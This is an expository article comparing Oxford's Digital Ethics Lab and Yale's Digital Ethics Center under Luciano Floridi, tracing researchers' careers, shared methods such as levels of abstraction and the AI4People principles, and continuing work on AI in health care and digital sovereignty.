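# Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab and the Yale Digital Ethics Center: people, methods and research compared

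## The two institutions and the people who link them

The Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a department of the University of Oxford, launched the Digital Ethics Lab (DELab), a research group, in May 2017. Yale University opened its own research center, the Digital Ethics Center (DEC), in 2023. The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi has directed both. Both work on digital ethics, the study of the moral problems that data, algorithms, AI and other digital technologies raise, and of ways to resolve them.

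Floridi was born in Rome in 1964 and began in logic and the theory of knowledge. According to the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) staff profile *Professor Luciano Floridi*, he took his doctorate at Warwick in 1990 and joined Oxford's philosophy faculty the same year. The OII made him its Professor of Philosophy and Ethics of Information in May 2013. His main theoretical project is a four-volume work on the philosophy of information, and the first two volumes appeared before the lab opened. The profile lists the European Commission, the House of Lords and the UK's data protection regulator among the bodies he has worked with, and Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Tencent among the funders of his research.

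Mariarosaria Taddeo joined the OII as a researcher in January 2016, sixteen months before the lab opened, and has stayed. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*, she took a master's degree at Bari and later held a Marie Curie fellowship at Hertfordshire. Floridi worked at both universities. He was associate professor of logic at Bari from 2002 to 2008 and held a chair at Hertfordshire from 2009 to 2014. This suggests that they knew each other early but does not prove it, because her profile gives no dates for either stay. A paper that Taddeo and Floridi wrote together in 2011, six years before the DELab, is firmer evidence. Öhman and Watson (2019) cite it in *The 2018 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab*.

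### What each body set out to do

In its launch announcement of 17 May 2017, the Oxford Internet Institute (2017) said the DELab would bring out the benefits of digital innovation while avoiding or mitigating its "risks and shortcomings". The lab would build on Oxford's experience in conceptual design, horizon scanning and foresight analysis. It would also do translational research, which turns ethical analysis into policy, law or professional practice. The announcement listed 23 areas of work, among them e-commerce, cyberconflicts, health, robotics, surveillance and virtual reality. Almost anything Yale's DEC later took up would fit under one of these headings, so a shared topic is weak evidence of a link unless the two institutions also shared people or papers on it.

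Six years later the stated aim had hardly changed. *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher*, a Yale Daily News article from the center's first term, quoted the DEC's promise on its website to enhance the benefits of digital innovation while mitigating "their risks and shortcomings". The overlap is too close to be an accident, and Floridi's explanations also match. In 2017 he warned that bad decisions about digital technology may be hard to reverse. In 2023 he told the student newspaper that he sometimes thinks of himself as the town's dentist, telling people to floss before it is too late.

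The Yale documents use a phrase that the 2017 announcement lacked. Floridi's *Jobs at Yale* (2023), dated 11 April 2023, advertised for researchers to study the governance, ethical, legal and social implications of digital technologies, which he shortens to GELSI. Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023) used nearly the same words and added that the center would sponsor public discussions with speakers including civil servants, lawmakers and people from the technology industry.

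The two bodies differ more in their institutional standing than in their aims. The DELab was a lab inside a department, whereas Floridi described the DEC as a unit of its own within Yale's Faculty of Arts and Sciences in a January 2023 announcement, preserved in mjd.id.au's *Floridi to Lead New Digital Ethics Center at Yale* (2023). He planned to hire a manager and several predoctoral and postdoctoral researchers. His teaching post is in a different part of the university, the Cognitive Science Program. Tamar Gendler, the faculty's dean, wanted the DEC to be a hub for people across Yale, and in its first term it ran a weekly workshop with the Jackson School of Global Affairs.

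The DEC began small. According to the Yale Daily News, in autumn 2023 it had a five-person research team, three international fellows and two undergraduate research assistants, besides Floridi. No head count survives from the DELab's launch, but ten people wrote the chapters of its first yearbook, which the editors describe as the work of the lab's members. The lab had at least ten members, since some may not have contributed. The DEC therefore seems to have started at roughly the size the Oxford group reached after a year or two.

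### The lab between 2021 and 2023

The Oxford Internet Institute's profile of Floridi is inconsistent about when he stopped directing the DELab. Its list of posts has him as director from May 2017 to June 2021, and as professor until July 2023. The biography higher up the same page still calls him director, but its last line announces his coming move to Yale. Apparently someone added to an old text without rewriting it. Exeter College, where he held a fellowship, also introduced him as the lab's director on 26 June 2023, two years after the listed end date.

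The dated list is the better evidence, because people copy old biographies, while a list of posts has to give an end date. Floridi may still have run the group in practice after his formal term ended.

No source reports that the lab itself closed in June 2021. The DELab's name was still in use in November 2022, when the publisher's description of *The 2021 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab* (Mökander and Ziosi 2022) called all the contributors members of the lab. The next volume, edited by Mazzi, came out in June 2023 as *The 2022 Yearbook of the Digital Governance Research Group*, but Springer kept it in the Digital Ethics Lab Yearbook series.

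A renaming would explain this, but the dates do not fit neatly. Marta Ziosi, who co-edited the last volume to carry the lab's name, appears on a staff list at Bologna as a member of a "Research Group on Digital Governance" at Exeter College. The list describes a degree due in May 2022 as still to come. If Ziosi's entry is equally old, the new name was in use months before the last DELab yearbook appeared. The group's location is also uncertain, since Ziosi's entry places it at Exeter College and Mazzi's biography places it at the OII. One group may have used two names for a while, or two groups may have shared most of their members.

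For the comparison with Yale, July 2023 marks only Floridi's departure from Oxford. By then, the OII had not listed him as a lab director for two years, and the Oxford group had already changed its name in print. His move cannot have caused any change in the group's work that began in 2021 or 2022.

### Bologna as a third base

Floridi already held a post at a second university when his listed term at the DELab ended. On 25 January 2021 the University of Bologna announced that it had appointed him as a professor by direct call, a route that Italy's research ministry supports to bring scholars home. The announcement described him as the current director of the DELab, which fits the OII's dates. He therefore held posts at both Oxford and Bologna for about two and a half years. He kept the Bologna chair when he left Oxford for Yale, and *Luciano Floridi*, a 2026 ISSNAF interview, lists him as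 both John K. Castle Professor at Yale and professor of sociology at Bologna.

Floridi directs the Centre for Digital Ethics (CEDE) in Bologna's Department of Legal Studies. Its name is easily confused with that of the Yale center, which Floridi's own job notice of April 2023 calls both "Digital Ethics Center" and "Center for Digital Ethics". The two are separate institutions, and a conference biography, OEB's *Luciano Floridi*, names him as director of each.

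CEDE's homepage gives no founding date, but its *Members* page suggests that the centre existed by about spring 2022. The page lists Floridi, an administrator and five researchers, whose subjects are open-source intelligence, AI in public health, accountability, decentralised finance and bias. Ziosi worked on bias. Her entry describes her as a doctoral student at the OII and a research fellow at CEDE, so her joint affiliation with Oxford and Bologna was on record before the DEC existed.

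Floridi still taught a course at the University of Bologna in 2023–24, his first academic year at Yale, according to the university's page *Luciano Floridi*. On the page, he thanks Emmie Hine, a doctoral student at Bologna who also worked at the DEC, for putting together the reading list.

Some of the people and ideas that went from Oxford to Yale passed through CEDE in Bologna. Some of the overlap between Oxford and Yale consists of people and ideas that each shares with Bologna.

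### Where the people went

Jessica Morley is the clearest case of a direct move. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Jess Morley* lists her as a master's student from October 2018 to August 2020 and a doctoral student from October 2020 to December 2023. She belonged to the DELab and worked on digital technology in health care under Floridi's supervision. A CV, Bold.pro's *Jessica Rose Morley*, lists her as a postdoctoral associate at the DEC from January 2024. The CV's summary still has blank template fields, but BMJ's *Jessica Morley* confirms the Yale post, though not its starting date.

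Hine took a longer route. Her CV, in the University of Bologna's *Emma Elizabeth Hine*, lists a master's degree from Oxford in August 2021, then a year as a software developer in Massachusetts, then a doctorate at Bologna. A profile from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Emmie Hine*, describes her as both a research associate at the DEC and a doctoral candidate at Bologna and KU Leuven. According to ChinaFile, by June 2026 she had finished the doctorate and was a researcher at the Safe AI Forum and a policy fellow at the DEC.

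Her publications show that author lists are an unreliable guide to people's careers. She worked for a software company for most of 2022, but that year she published two papers with Floridi and a third with a larger group that included Morley, Taddeo and the Oxford researcher Huw Roberts. Academic papers often come out long after the work is done, and this group evidently wrote with people who had left.

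Taddeo and Roberts remained at Oxford. Taddeo became an associate professor in January 2020, and in September 2023, two months after Floridi's post ended, the university gave her the title Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies. This is a title of distinction, a personal honour, so she did not succeed to Floridi's chair. She leads a research group of the same name, which works on AI in defence and security. The Oxford Internet Institute's page for the group lists Roberts as a doctoral student and an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. The page does not present the group as the DELab's successor.

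The DEC also took on people with no apparent link to Oxford. Renée Sirbu was a postgraduate researcher there when she spoke to the Yale Daily News in the center's first term. Syed AbuMusab, a philosopher whose dissertation asked what kind of social entity a chatbot is, holds a postdoctoral post at the center, according to MINT Lab's *Syed AbuMusab*. Neither source links either researcher to Oxford, but the newspaper gives no career history for Sirbu, so the omission is weak evidence in her case. CEDE lists Claudio Novelli as a postdoctoral researcher with doctoral work at Bologna and Luxembourg and no Oxford post, but the list predates the DEC and so doesn't show whether he went on to Yale.

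The table sets out these careers. It counts a joint affiliation only where a profile or announcement states one.

| Group | Person | Posts and dates | Joint affiliation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from Oxford to Yale | Luciano Floridi | OII professor, May 2013–July 2023; DELab director, May 2017–June 2021; DEC founding director from July 2023 | Oxford and Bologna, then Yale and Bologna | Oxford Internet Institute; ISSNAF |
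| Moved from Oxford to Yale | Jessica Morley | OII master's student, 2018–2020, and doctoral student, October 2020–December 2023; DEC postdoctoral associate from January 2024 | None stated | Oxford Internet Institute; Bold.pro |
| Came through Oxford and Bologna | Emmie Hine | Oxford master's degree, August 2021; later doctoral candidate and DEC research associate; DEC policy fellow by June 2026 | Yale, Bologna and KU Leuven | University of Bologna; Australian Institute of International Affairs; ChinaFile |
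| Came through Oxford and Bologna | Marta Ziosi | OII doctoral student and CEDE research fellow, about 2022; no Yale post listed | Oxford and Bologna | Centre for Digital Ethics |
| Stayed at Oxford | Mariarosaria Taddeo | OII since January 2016; professor since September 2023 | None with Yale | Oxford Internet Institute |
| Stayed at Oxford | Huw Roberts | OII doctoral student; no dates given | Oxford and the Royal United Services Institute | Oxford Internet Institute |
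| No Oxford post listed | Renée Sirbu | DEC postgraduate researcher, autumn 2023 | None stated | Yale Daily News |
| No Oxford post listed | Syed AbuMusab | DEC postdoctoral associate; no dates given | Yale and MINT Lab (research affiliate) | MINT Lab |
| No Oxford post listed | Claudio Novelli | CEDE postdoctoral researcher, about 2022; no Yale post listed | None stated | Centre for Digital Ethics |

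Most of the people who made up the DELab are missing from this table. Its yearbooks alone had nine editors across five volumes, covering 2018 to 2022. Carl Öhman and David Watson edited the 2018 volume, Burr and Milano (2020) edited *The 2019 yearbook of the digital ethics lab*, and Cowls and Morley (2021) edited *The 2020 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab*. Jakob Mökander and Ziosi edited the 2021 volume, and Francesca Mazzi edited the 2022 volume.

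The yearbooks are a good but imperfect record of the lab's members. The editors of the 2018 volume and the publisher of the 2021 volume describe the contributors as lab members. Hine was a member by that standard because she has a chapter in the 2021 volume, although she had left Oxford more than a year before it appeared. The library record for the 2019 volume lists thirteen authors but no affiliations.

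The yearbooks also don't show where anyone went next, including Watson and Mökander, though other profiles fill in some of the gaps. Josh Cowls had been at the OII on and off since 2012. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Josh Cowls* dates the end of his doctoral studies to July 2023, the month Floridi left, but it lists no later post, and the shared date is no sign that he followed Floridi. Mazzi was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's business school while she edited the last yearbook. CPDP's *Corinne Cath* places Cath, who wrote for the first two yearbooks, at Delft, then at the Open Tech Fund, and now at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, where she runs the digital team. Yale was one destination among several, so the DEC should not be taken for a relocated DELab.

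### Floridi and Taddeo as co-authors and co-editors

The longest-running link between the two universities is the working partnership between Floridi and Taddeo, who edited the DELab yearbook series together. The 2018 volume lists both of them at the lab and at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The first yearbook adopted its definition of the field from their paper *What is data ethics?* (2016), which divides it into the ethics of data, algorithms and practices. They wrote that volume's overview of digital ethics with Cath. In 2018 they published *How AI can be a force for good* in the journal *Science*. Oxford listed the paper in its submission to REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research, to support a case about the impact of Floridi's work.

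Taddeo and Floridi also often wrote with junior members of the lab. Roberts led two articles, in 2021 and 2022, that compare how governments approach AI, with Cowls, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi among the co-authors of both. The 2022 yearbook contains a chapter on human rights and COVID-19 vaccine passports by Hine, Morley, Taddeo and Floridi. The yearbook came out in June 2023, a month before Floridi's post at Oxford ended. Three of the chapter's four authors went on to work at the DEC, and one stayed at the OII.

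The two edited *A Companion to Digital Ethics* together, and Wiley published it in 2025, two years after the move. The book is good evidence that they were still working together, but weaker evidence of a new collaboration between Oxford and Yale, because a reference work of this kind can take years to put together and may have begun while both editors were at the Oxford Internet Institute. The institute lists it among Taddeo's recent books and doesn't mention a post for her at Yale.

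## Methods shared by the Oxford lab and the Yale center

Floridi worked out his main method years before either institution existed. *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (Floridi, 2008) defended it when other philosophers were attacking the whole idea of analysing things at different levels. He later set it out as a procedure in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, which lists his affiliations as Hertfordshire and Oxford. He brought the method to both the DELab and the DEC.

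### Levels of abstraction

A level of abstraction is the set of features someone chooses when describing a system. The idea comes from computer science, where designers decide which details of a system a user can see. Floridi calls each feature an observable, which consists of a variable, the values it can take, and a statement of what it stands for. Colour, with the values red, amber and green, may be the only observable needed to describe a traffic light in Rome. In Oxford, colour needs a fourth value because British lights show red and amber together for part of the cycle. An engineer building the light would record wavelength instead. All three descriptions are correct, and which one to use depends on the purpose.

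Formally, a level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. The analyst also has to give a rule for which combinations of their values can occur. For example, the observables for four traffic lights at a crossroads allow all four to be green at once, but this never happens at a working junction. The observables and the rule together give a model of the system.

In ethics the method has four steps: state the purpose, choose the observables that matter for it, use them to model the system, and then evaluate the system. Floridi's formal definitions end with the model, so ethics adds the evaluation. The order matters because the choice of observables determines which questions an analyst can answer. In Floridi's example, an analyst must record a long run of coin tosses, rather than a single toss, to ask whether the coin is fair.

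The computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen asked in *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2014) whether it is clear what a level is and how to specify one. He suggested adding notes to each level to explain the perspective behind it. The problem is serious for ethics because the formal definition doesn't specify which observables are right for a given purpose. Two people can follow every step and still disagree because one has left out something the other cares about. The method helps them find where they disagree, but they have to settle the disagreement some other way.

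The DEC teaches the method to newcomers. Its first workshop series, in autumn 2023, included a session called "Methodology: How to Develop Ethical Evaluations". Floridi opened the 2024 series with levels of abstraction, according to Yale Daily News' *New workshop series on digital ethics sparks multidisciplinary interest*. That series had ten weekly 75-minute sessions and was open to anyone at Yale, whatever their background. The workshops are good evidence that the method moved to Yale, but not of how often the center's researchers use it in their papers.

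### One risk-prediction tool, two verdicts

Many health systems use software to predict which patients will be admitted to hospital, so that doctors can intervene early. Whether such a tool is good depends on the level of description.

If the purpose is to find out how well the software predicts hospital admission, the observables are each patient's risk score and whether the patient was later admitted. Researchers usually summarise these in a C-statistic, the chance that a random patient who was admitted had a higher score than a random patient who was not. A C-statistic of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In *Promising algorithms to perilous applications* (2024), Oddy, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 28 tools of this kind and found C-statistics from 0.67 to 0.90 in the populations the tools were built for, so many of them look good on this description.

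If the purpose is to find out whether patients are better off, the observables become admissions, emergency visits and time in hospital, with and without the tool. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive risk stratification model*, reported a trial of a tool called PRISM in 32 general practices with more than 230,000 patients. The practices began using it in turn, in random order, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those still waiting. The aim was to reduce hospital admissions, but Oddy and colleagues report that the odds of admission rose by 44%. If 100 in every 1,000 patients would have been admitted without the tool, that increase would make it about 138. Emergency visits, time in hospital and the practices' workload also rose.

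The trial tested the software together with how practices used its scores, so bad predictions need not be the cause. Oddy and colleagues think bad predictions are unlikely to be the main reason such programmes fail, because the tools mostly kept their accuracy when researchers tested them on new data. More admissions are also not always bad for patients. Some people may have needed hospital care that their doctors had missed, but an analyst would have to add another observable, such as deaths, to find out. In a programme built around a different tool, the Elder Risk Assessment Index, mortality rose by 10.8 percentage points.

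The result of an evaluation also depends on whose outcomes the analyst counts. In one study of Johns Hopkins ACG, a widely used American system, patients the software selected did slightly better (odds ratio 0.91) and those it did not select did worse (odds ratio 1.19), so an analyst who followed only the selected patients would have called the programme a success.

Accurate prediction tools can benefit patients. HealthITAnalytics' *Exploring the role of AI in healthcare risk stratification* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that two hospitals in San Diego installed in December 2022. It predicted sepsis accurately, and deaths fell. The researchers compared patients before and after the installation, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other things may have changed at the same time. Sepsis has a known treatment that works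 best when started early, whereas a high risk of hospital admission for any reason does not point to one treatment. In the interview study *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management*, a GP said that new tools "have to be coupled with some kind of intervention".

### Five principles and how to apply them

Levels of abstraction help to describe a system, but they don't supply the values by which to judge it. For those, the Oxford group turned to principles. In November 2018 Floridi and colleagues published an ethical framework for AI through AI4People, a European forum on the social effects of AI. It has five principles, which Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, summarise as follows:

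- Beneficence: AI should benefit people and the environment, and respect them.
- Non-maleficence: it should be robust and secure.
- Autonomy: it should respect human values.
- Justice: it should be fair.
- Explicability: people should be able to understand it, and someone should be accountable for it.

The AI4People group compared six sets of principles, 47 principles in all, and found that most fitted the four traditional principles of medical ethics. It added a fifth, explicability. Morley and colleagues concede that explicability is not a moral principle like the other four. They treat it as a second-order principle, valuable because it helps people check whether a system meets the others.

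They also point to an emerging consensus. By May 2019 the European Commission, the OECD and a Beijing research academy had all published similar lists, and a review of 84 documents found five themes that each appeared in more than half of them. But they call the consensus "fragile", because the lists differ in wording, have gaps and carry no legal force. The Commission's list, for instance, has four headings, none of them for beneficence. The agreement is also less independent than it looks, because Floridi's own framework and the Commission's list had at least one person in common. The Oxford Internet Institute lists him as a member of the Commission's expert group on AI.

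Critics usually object that such principles are too abstract to be useful. They don't help an engineer decide what to build, or what to do when two principles conflict, for example when the most accurate model is also the hardest to explain. Morley and colleagues accept much of this. They cite a survey in which 79% of technology workers wanted practical help with ethical questions, and interviews at five companies whose developers knew that ethics mattered but had no tools for it.

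They suspected that the tools existed but had not reached the companies. To find them, they searched the academic databases Scopus and PhilPapers, the preprint server arXiv, and Google. The first searches, in February 2019, returned more than 1,000 results, and they added new ones until mid-July. They checked whether each result was relevant, whether a developer could act on it, and whether it applied across industries. They reviewed 425 sources in total, some of which were theoretical papers rather than tools.

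They then sorted their findings into a grid, with the five principles down the side and seven stages of development across the top: business case, design, data collection, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. A developer worried about harm could read along the non-maleficence row and find a privacy impact assessment for design, code that removes unneeded personal data for data collection, and an audit procedure for monitoring.

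The grid was meant to prompt discussion among developers, not to make them tick every box. This approach draws on Floridi's distinction between two ways of building ethics into a design. A speed bump slows every driver, including an ambulance crew, while a speed camera leaves drivers free to speed in an emergency and pay the fine. Floridi calls the camera "pro-ethical" because it makes people face a choice but leaves the decision to them.

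The tools were unevenly spread across the grid. The largest cluster was for explaining a model's output during testing, which the authors attributed partly to explanation seeming like a problem mathematics can solve. They doubted that these statistical tools give people explanations they can use. A mortgage lender that rejected someone because of her gender could truthfully tell her that a higher income would have changed the result, without mentioning the real reason. Almost all the tools for beneficence were for the planning stages. Few tools of any kind dealt with a system's effects on individuals once it was in use, and fewer still with its effects on society. Most tools were also hard to use because they had little documentation and required expert skills.

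This answers the complaint about engineers better than the complaint about conflicts between principles. The paper recommends that developers weigh trade-offs openly and record how they did it. It does not rank the principles, and argues that the right balance depends on the context. In a national security system, for example, avoiding harm may matter much more than explicability. This is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the developers. The paper also did not test whether any of the tools worked, and calls for others to do so.

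### A later review that measured results

The 2024 review addressed the kind of question that the 2019 paper had left open, but about different software. The tools in the 2019 grid help developers build AI ethically, whereas the 28 tools in the review are prediction systems, some built with machine learning, that health services use to decide which patients get extra attention.

Oddy and colleagues wanted to know how well such tools predict the use of health care, and whether using them brings any benefit. They searched three medical databases on 18 July 2023 and screened 3,897 articles. They kept the 51 studies that applied a tool to general primary care populations and used routinely collected data, excluding studies of people with a particular disease or a recent hospital stay.

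Researchers had tested half of the 28 tools on a population other than the one used to build them, but only two in another country. Three of the highest C-statistics came from machine-learning tools, none of which had been tested on an outside population. Only ten of the 51 studies looked at what happened when doctors used a tool with real patients, and five of those were randomised trials. About a third of these reports showed some benefit, but most found no change or an increase in the use of care. The reviewers concluded that the evidence does not support further integrating such tools into care for the general population.

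Both reviews collect many tools and find that people have put much more work into making them than into checking whether they help. The later review has firmer evidence. In 2019 the authors placed each source in the grid by their own judgement. In 2024 two reviewers screened the articles separately, a third settled disagreements, and the team used a standard instrument to rate each study's risk of bias. Most importantly, the later review included measured outcomes, such as admissions and deaths. Still, the studies differed too much for the authors to pool their results, and there were only ten studies from which to judge 28 tools.

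The 2024 review is part of Morley's own path from Oxford to Yale and offers little evidence of a house method at the DEC. She was its third author, and Floridi was not an author. Christopher Oddy and Joe Zhang designed the study and screened the articles, and Morley decided the cases on which they disagreed. Zhang had funding through Imperial College London. The paper describes Morley as a Wellcome Trust doctoral fellow, which fits her time at Oxford, and the search took place about five months before the Yale start date on her CV. The 2019 paper had four authors, all working at either the OII or Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency, and Morley was the first. The authorship therefore doesn't support reading the two papers as a turn from philosophy at Oxford to evidence at Yale, although the Yale Digital Ethics Center (2025) encouraged that reading when it congratulated Morley on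 "her paper" after the journal named the review among its ten best of 2024.

Its warning has had limited effect so far, at least in England. THIS Institute's *Bringing modern risk-prediction tools into primary care* (2026) notes that several national plans there include such tools, although the ones it discusses predict disease rather than the use of services.

### GELSI and the search for other skills

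GELSI, the label in Floridi's first job notice for Yale, adds governance to ELSI (ethical, legal and social implications), an older label from human genome research. Using all four headings keeps an analyst from treating a problem as purely moral or purely legal. For a risk-prediction tool, governance covers who audits it and who can withdraw it. The ethical question is whether it harms the patients it does not flag. The legal question is whether it counts as a medical device, which Oddy and colleagues asked British and American regulators to clarify. Its social effects include extra work for doctors. The checklist has no rule for weighing one kind of problem against another.

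Floridi used the label again to describe the center's mission at the 2024 workshops. In May 2025 the center announced a paper by Renée Sirbu and Floridi that applies the four headings to biocomputing, which uses biological materials such as DNA to compute. Later job notices don't always use the label. In *several postdocs available at Yale's Digital Ethics Center*, which had a March 2026 deadline, Floridi asked for people interested in the "human, societal, and environmental implications" of digital technologies. Apart from the mention of the environment, the work described is much the same despite the new wording.

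In February 2025, the Yale Digital Ethics Center advertised two kinds of postdoctoral post on the same day, one of them for people with a background in social data science, which uses large datasets to study how people behave. Conceptual analysis and literature reviews don't require that training, so the center apparently wanted a wider range of methods. But the advertisement shows only what the center hoped to find, and a researcher in the post and published studies that use such data would be better evidence.

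### Advice, funding and independence

Both groups also describe their work as translational, and at Oxford much of the translation took place through committees. The Oxford Internet Institute lists unpaid advisory roles for Floridi with Britain's data protection and financial regulators, the Council of Europe and a Vatican committee on AI ethics, among many others. The lab also took ideas from these bodies. The seven stages in the 2019 grid come from an auditing framework by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and Floridi sat on its technology panel. He also served on an ethics committee at Digital Catapult, where two of his co-authors on the 2019 paper worked. These positions show that he had access to policymakers, but they are much weaker evidence that policymakers changed anything because of him.

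Luciano Floridi had similar ambitions for the Yale center. In its first term, he told the Yale Daily News that it could influence legislation and business strategies, and it has since worked with US state legislators.

Some of the organisations that Floridi advised also paid for his research. His declaration at Oxford covers five years and lists eleven sources of funding, including five companies (Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft and Tencent), the European Commission, a British research council and the university itself. He sat, unpaid, on a Facebook working group on digital ethics and on an external advisory council at Google.

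Critics of such arrangements argue that company money can shape AI ethics even if no company dictates a conclusion. Researchers may drift towards questions that suit their funders, such as how to build a system responsibly, and away from whether anyone should build it. The funder also gains a reputation for taking ethics seriously. *From What to How* offers some support for this criticism. It aims to help developers build AI well, and it warns that ethical failures could turn the public against the technology and slow its adoption. But Morley and colleagues also say that a fully ethical approach may put the first company to try it at a disadvantage, which a sponsor is unlikely to welcome. Floridi's declaration gives no amounts and does not match funders to projects, so it cannot show whether the money influenced any particular paper.

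In 2019 Floridi defined "ethics bluewashing", his term for what others call ethics washing, as making misleading claims or taking superficial measures so that an organisation looks more ethical than it is. He described "ethics shopping" as picking principles to justify what one already does, and "ethics shirking" as doing less ethical work wherever it seems to bring less return. These definitions count in his favour, since they would apply to a company that paid for ethics research only to improve its image. They aren't conclusive, though, because he names no company, so they do a funder little harm.

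Less public information is available about the DEC's own funding. The Yale Daily News names one co-sponsor of the 2024 workshops, Yale's Schmidt Program on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power. The April 2023 and March 2026 recruitment notices name no outside funder for the posts they advertise. Neither fact shows who pays for the center's research, or whether any of the companies that supported Floridi at Oxford still support him.

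## Research topics that continued from Oxford to Yale

Floridi and his Oxford colleagues published on health care, digital sovereignty and socially beneficial AI before he left for Yale, and all three subjects appear again in work from his Yale years. Health care has the strongest evidence that people, concepts and methods carried over as well as the subject.

### Health care

*The Debate on the Ethics of AI in Health Care*, by Morley, Machado and colleagues, aims to map the ethical problems that AI would bring to medicine, so that policymakers could deal with them early. It is evidently a first version of a review that the group published in 2020. Six of its seven authors, including Taddeo and Floridi, gave the OII as an affiliation. For the published version, the group searched five databases and kept 156 papers.

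They sorted the problems into three kinds. Epistemic concerns are about poor evidence. For example, a smartwatch may report an irregular heartbeat only because its sensor cannot read the wearer's pulse. Normative concerns are about unfair results and changes in what counts as good care. Traceability concerns arise when something goes wrong and nobody can tell who or what was responsible. The scheme came from a 2016 paper on algorithms in general that Taddeo and Floridi co-wrote.

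The group then looked for each kind of problem at six levels: the individual, relations between patient and doctor, groups, institutions, the health sector and society. For example, a heart monitor may advise its wearer to exercise. If the wearer's heart fails anyway, other people may blame him for ignoring the advice, although the device may have been faulty. Such monitors are also less accurate on darker skin, so a whole group may get worse advice and then look irresponsible to insurers. If the data go to a doctor instead, the doctor appears to be liable under current law for a mistake, even one that the software caused. Morley and colleagues call these six levels "levels of abstraction", but they use the term more loosely than Floridi does in his formal method, because each of their levels is a scale of society with no list of observables.

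*The Ethics of AI in Health Care* (Morley and Floridi, 2024) updated the review and kept its scheme almost unchanged, with the same three kinds of concern and the same six levels. Both authors now gave Yale's DEC as an affiliation. The review and its update link the two institutions more closely than any other pair of papers.

In 2025 they took up a different question, why AI had done so little for patients. Fondazione Giorgio Cini's *Global Health in the Age of AI* (2026) reprints two articles about it. Both came out of a three-day symposium of more than 40 experts that the foundation and the DEC held in Venice in November 2024. The longer article, which *Minds and Machines* published in September 2025, has 25 authors, including Morley, Hine, Sirbu and Floridi at the DEC and Roberts at the OII. People at Yale and Oxford were therefore still writing together two years after Floridi's move.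 Morley and Floridi wrote the shorter article, *Closing the AI Benefits Gap*.

The "benefits gap" is the difference between what AI could do for health and what it has done. According to the symposium article, fewer than 2% of AI models get past the prototype stage, and those that do are concentrated in narrow specialties and well-funded hospitals. The article attributes the gap to ethical uncertainty, poor data, missing or outdated infrastructure, weak evidence, lack of public trust and unclear regulation. In India, for example, even large hospitals often open a new file at each visit, which makes it hard for software to follow a patient's history. On evidence, a review of 64 randomised trials of AI found that the most common outcome measured was how closely the system's use matched its developers' intentions. Fewer than 10% of the trials measured outcomes that mattered more to clinical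 care.

Researchers build many models only to test an idea, so the 2% figure does not mean that 98% of useful tools failed. The authors also accept that slow adoption may partly be sensible caution.

IBM's Watson for Oncology, software that recommends cancer treatments, appears in both the Oxford review and the symposium article. The review cites it as an example of misguided evidence, because its training data were mostly Western and it performed worse for Chinese patients. The symposium article describes its failed adoption at Manipal, an Indian hospital group that introduced it in 2016. Within a year it counted as a failure because its advice did not suit local patients or practice. The defect is much the same in both cases, but the Oxford authors worried about the patients it might harm, while the later authors also worried that such failures would put hospitals off better tools.

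The symposium article is also harder on ethical principles. Besides the familiar complaints that principles are too abstract and can conflict, its authors object that there are too many sets of them and that most come from Western bioethics. This is partly self-criticism, since Floridi had led the work on the AI4People principles. In place of another set, the authors propose five requirements for a health system:

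- Clinical data should move safely between patients, clinicians, developers and regulators.
- Clinicians should be able to check AI advice and overrule it.
- The system should actively protect values such as equal access.
- Developers should have to show that their tools improve outcomes, and the law should make clear who is liable for harm.
- Environmental costs should count in every decision.

In *Closing the AI Benefits Gap*, Morley and Floridi argue that even good infrastructure will not help if AI has the wrong purpose. They say too much of the effort goes into predicting and managing the health of individuals, including with risk-prediction tools like the 28 Morley had helped review. They think this shifts responsibility from health systems to patients and gives policymakers an excuse to avoid the social causes of illness. They want the people who use and run health systems to agree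 on goals for whole populations, and then build AI to serve those goals. Morley made a similar case to Britain's National Health Service in March 2025, according to Digital Health's *NHS ‘missing opportunity to leverage AI’ says Morley* (2025). The proposal is still at an early stage, because it leaves open what the goals should be and how to measure them.

The emphasis moved from listing risks to explaining why benefits were missing, but less sharply than the titles suggest. The Oxford authors deliberately left evidence of efficacy out of their review because the problem affects all digital health, not only AI. They already feared that ethical mistakes would lead the public to reject useful technology, and complained that research paid too much attention to individuals. The Yale-period articles explain much more fully why tools fail in practice, and demand that AI serve populations first.

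### Digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is control over data, software, infrastructure and standards. It became urgent for governments during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they wanted phone apps to trace infected people's contacts. Apple and Google offered a system that limited the data an app could collect. Britain and Germany had trouble building their own apps and accepted the companies' terms. France found the limits too strict for its health policy and built an independent app. Britain and Germany gave up some control because they thought the benefits were worth it, so more sovereignty is not always better.

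The Oxford group's 2021 article treated digital sovereignty as a way to safeguard European values, so control was to rest with the European Union as well as its member states. A 2025 article from Floridi's Yale period is about the United States and defines digital sovereignty as "the state's legitimate control over the digital domain". The word "legitimate" distinguishes a government's authority from the mere power of a company. Apple and Google, for example, could decide how contact-tracing apps worked on their phones, but voters had not authorised them to do so.

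The later article examines the economic side of sovereignty through US antitrust cases from 1994 to 2025 against companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It compares four schools of antitrust thought. The Chicago school focuses mainly on whether a company's conduct harms consumers, for instance by raising prices, while the New Brandeisian school objects to concentrated private power as such. US regulators have tried to consider privacy, innovation and market structure as well as prices, but the courts often keep to Chicago-style reasoning. The regulators have responded by pursuing New Brandeisian aims with traditional arguments about consumer welfare.

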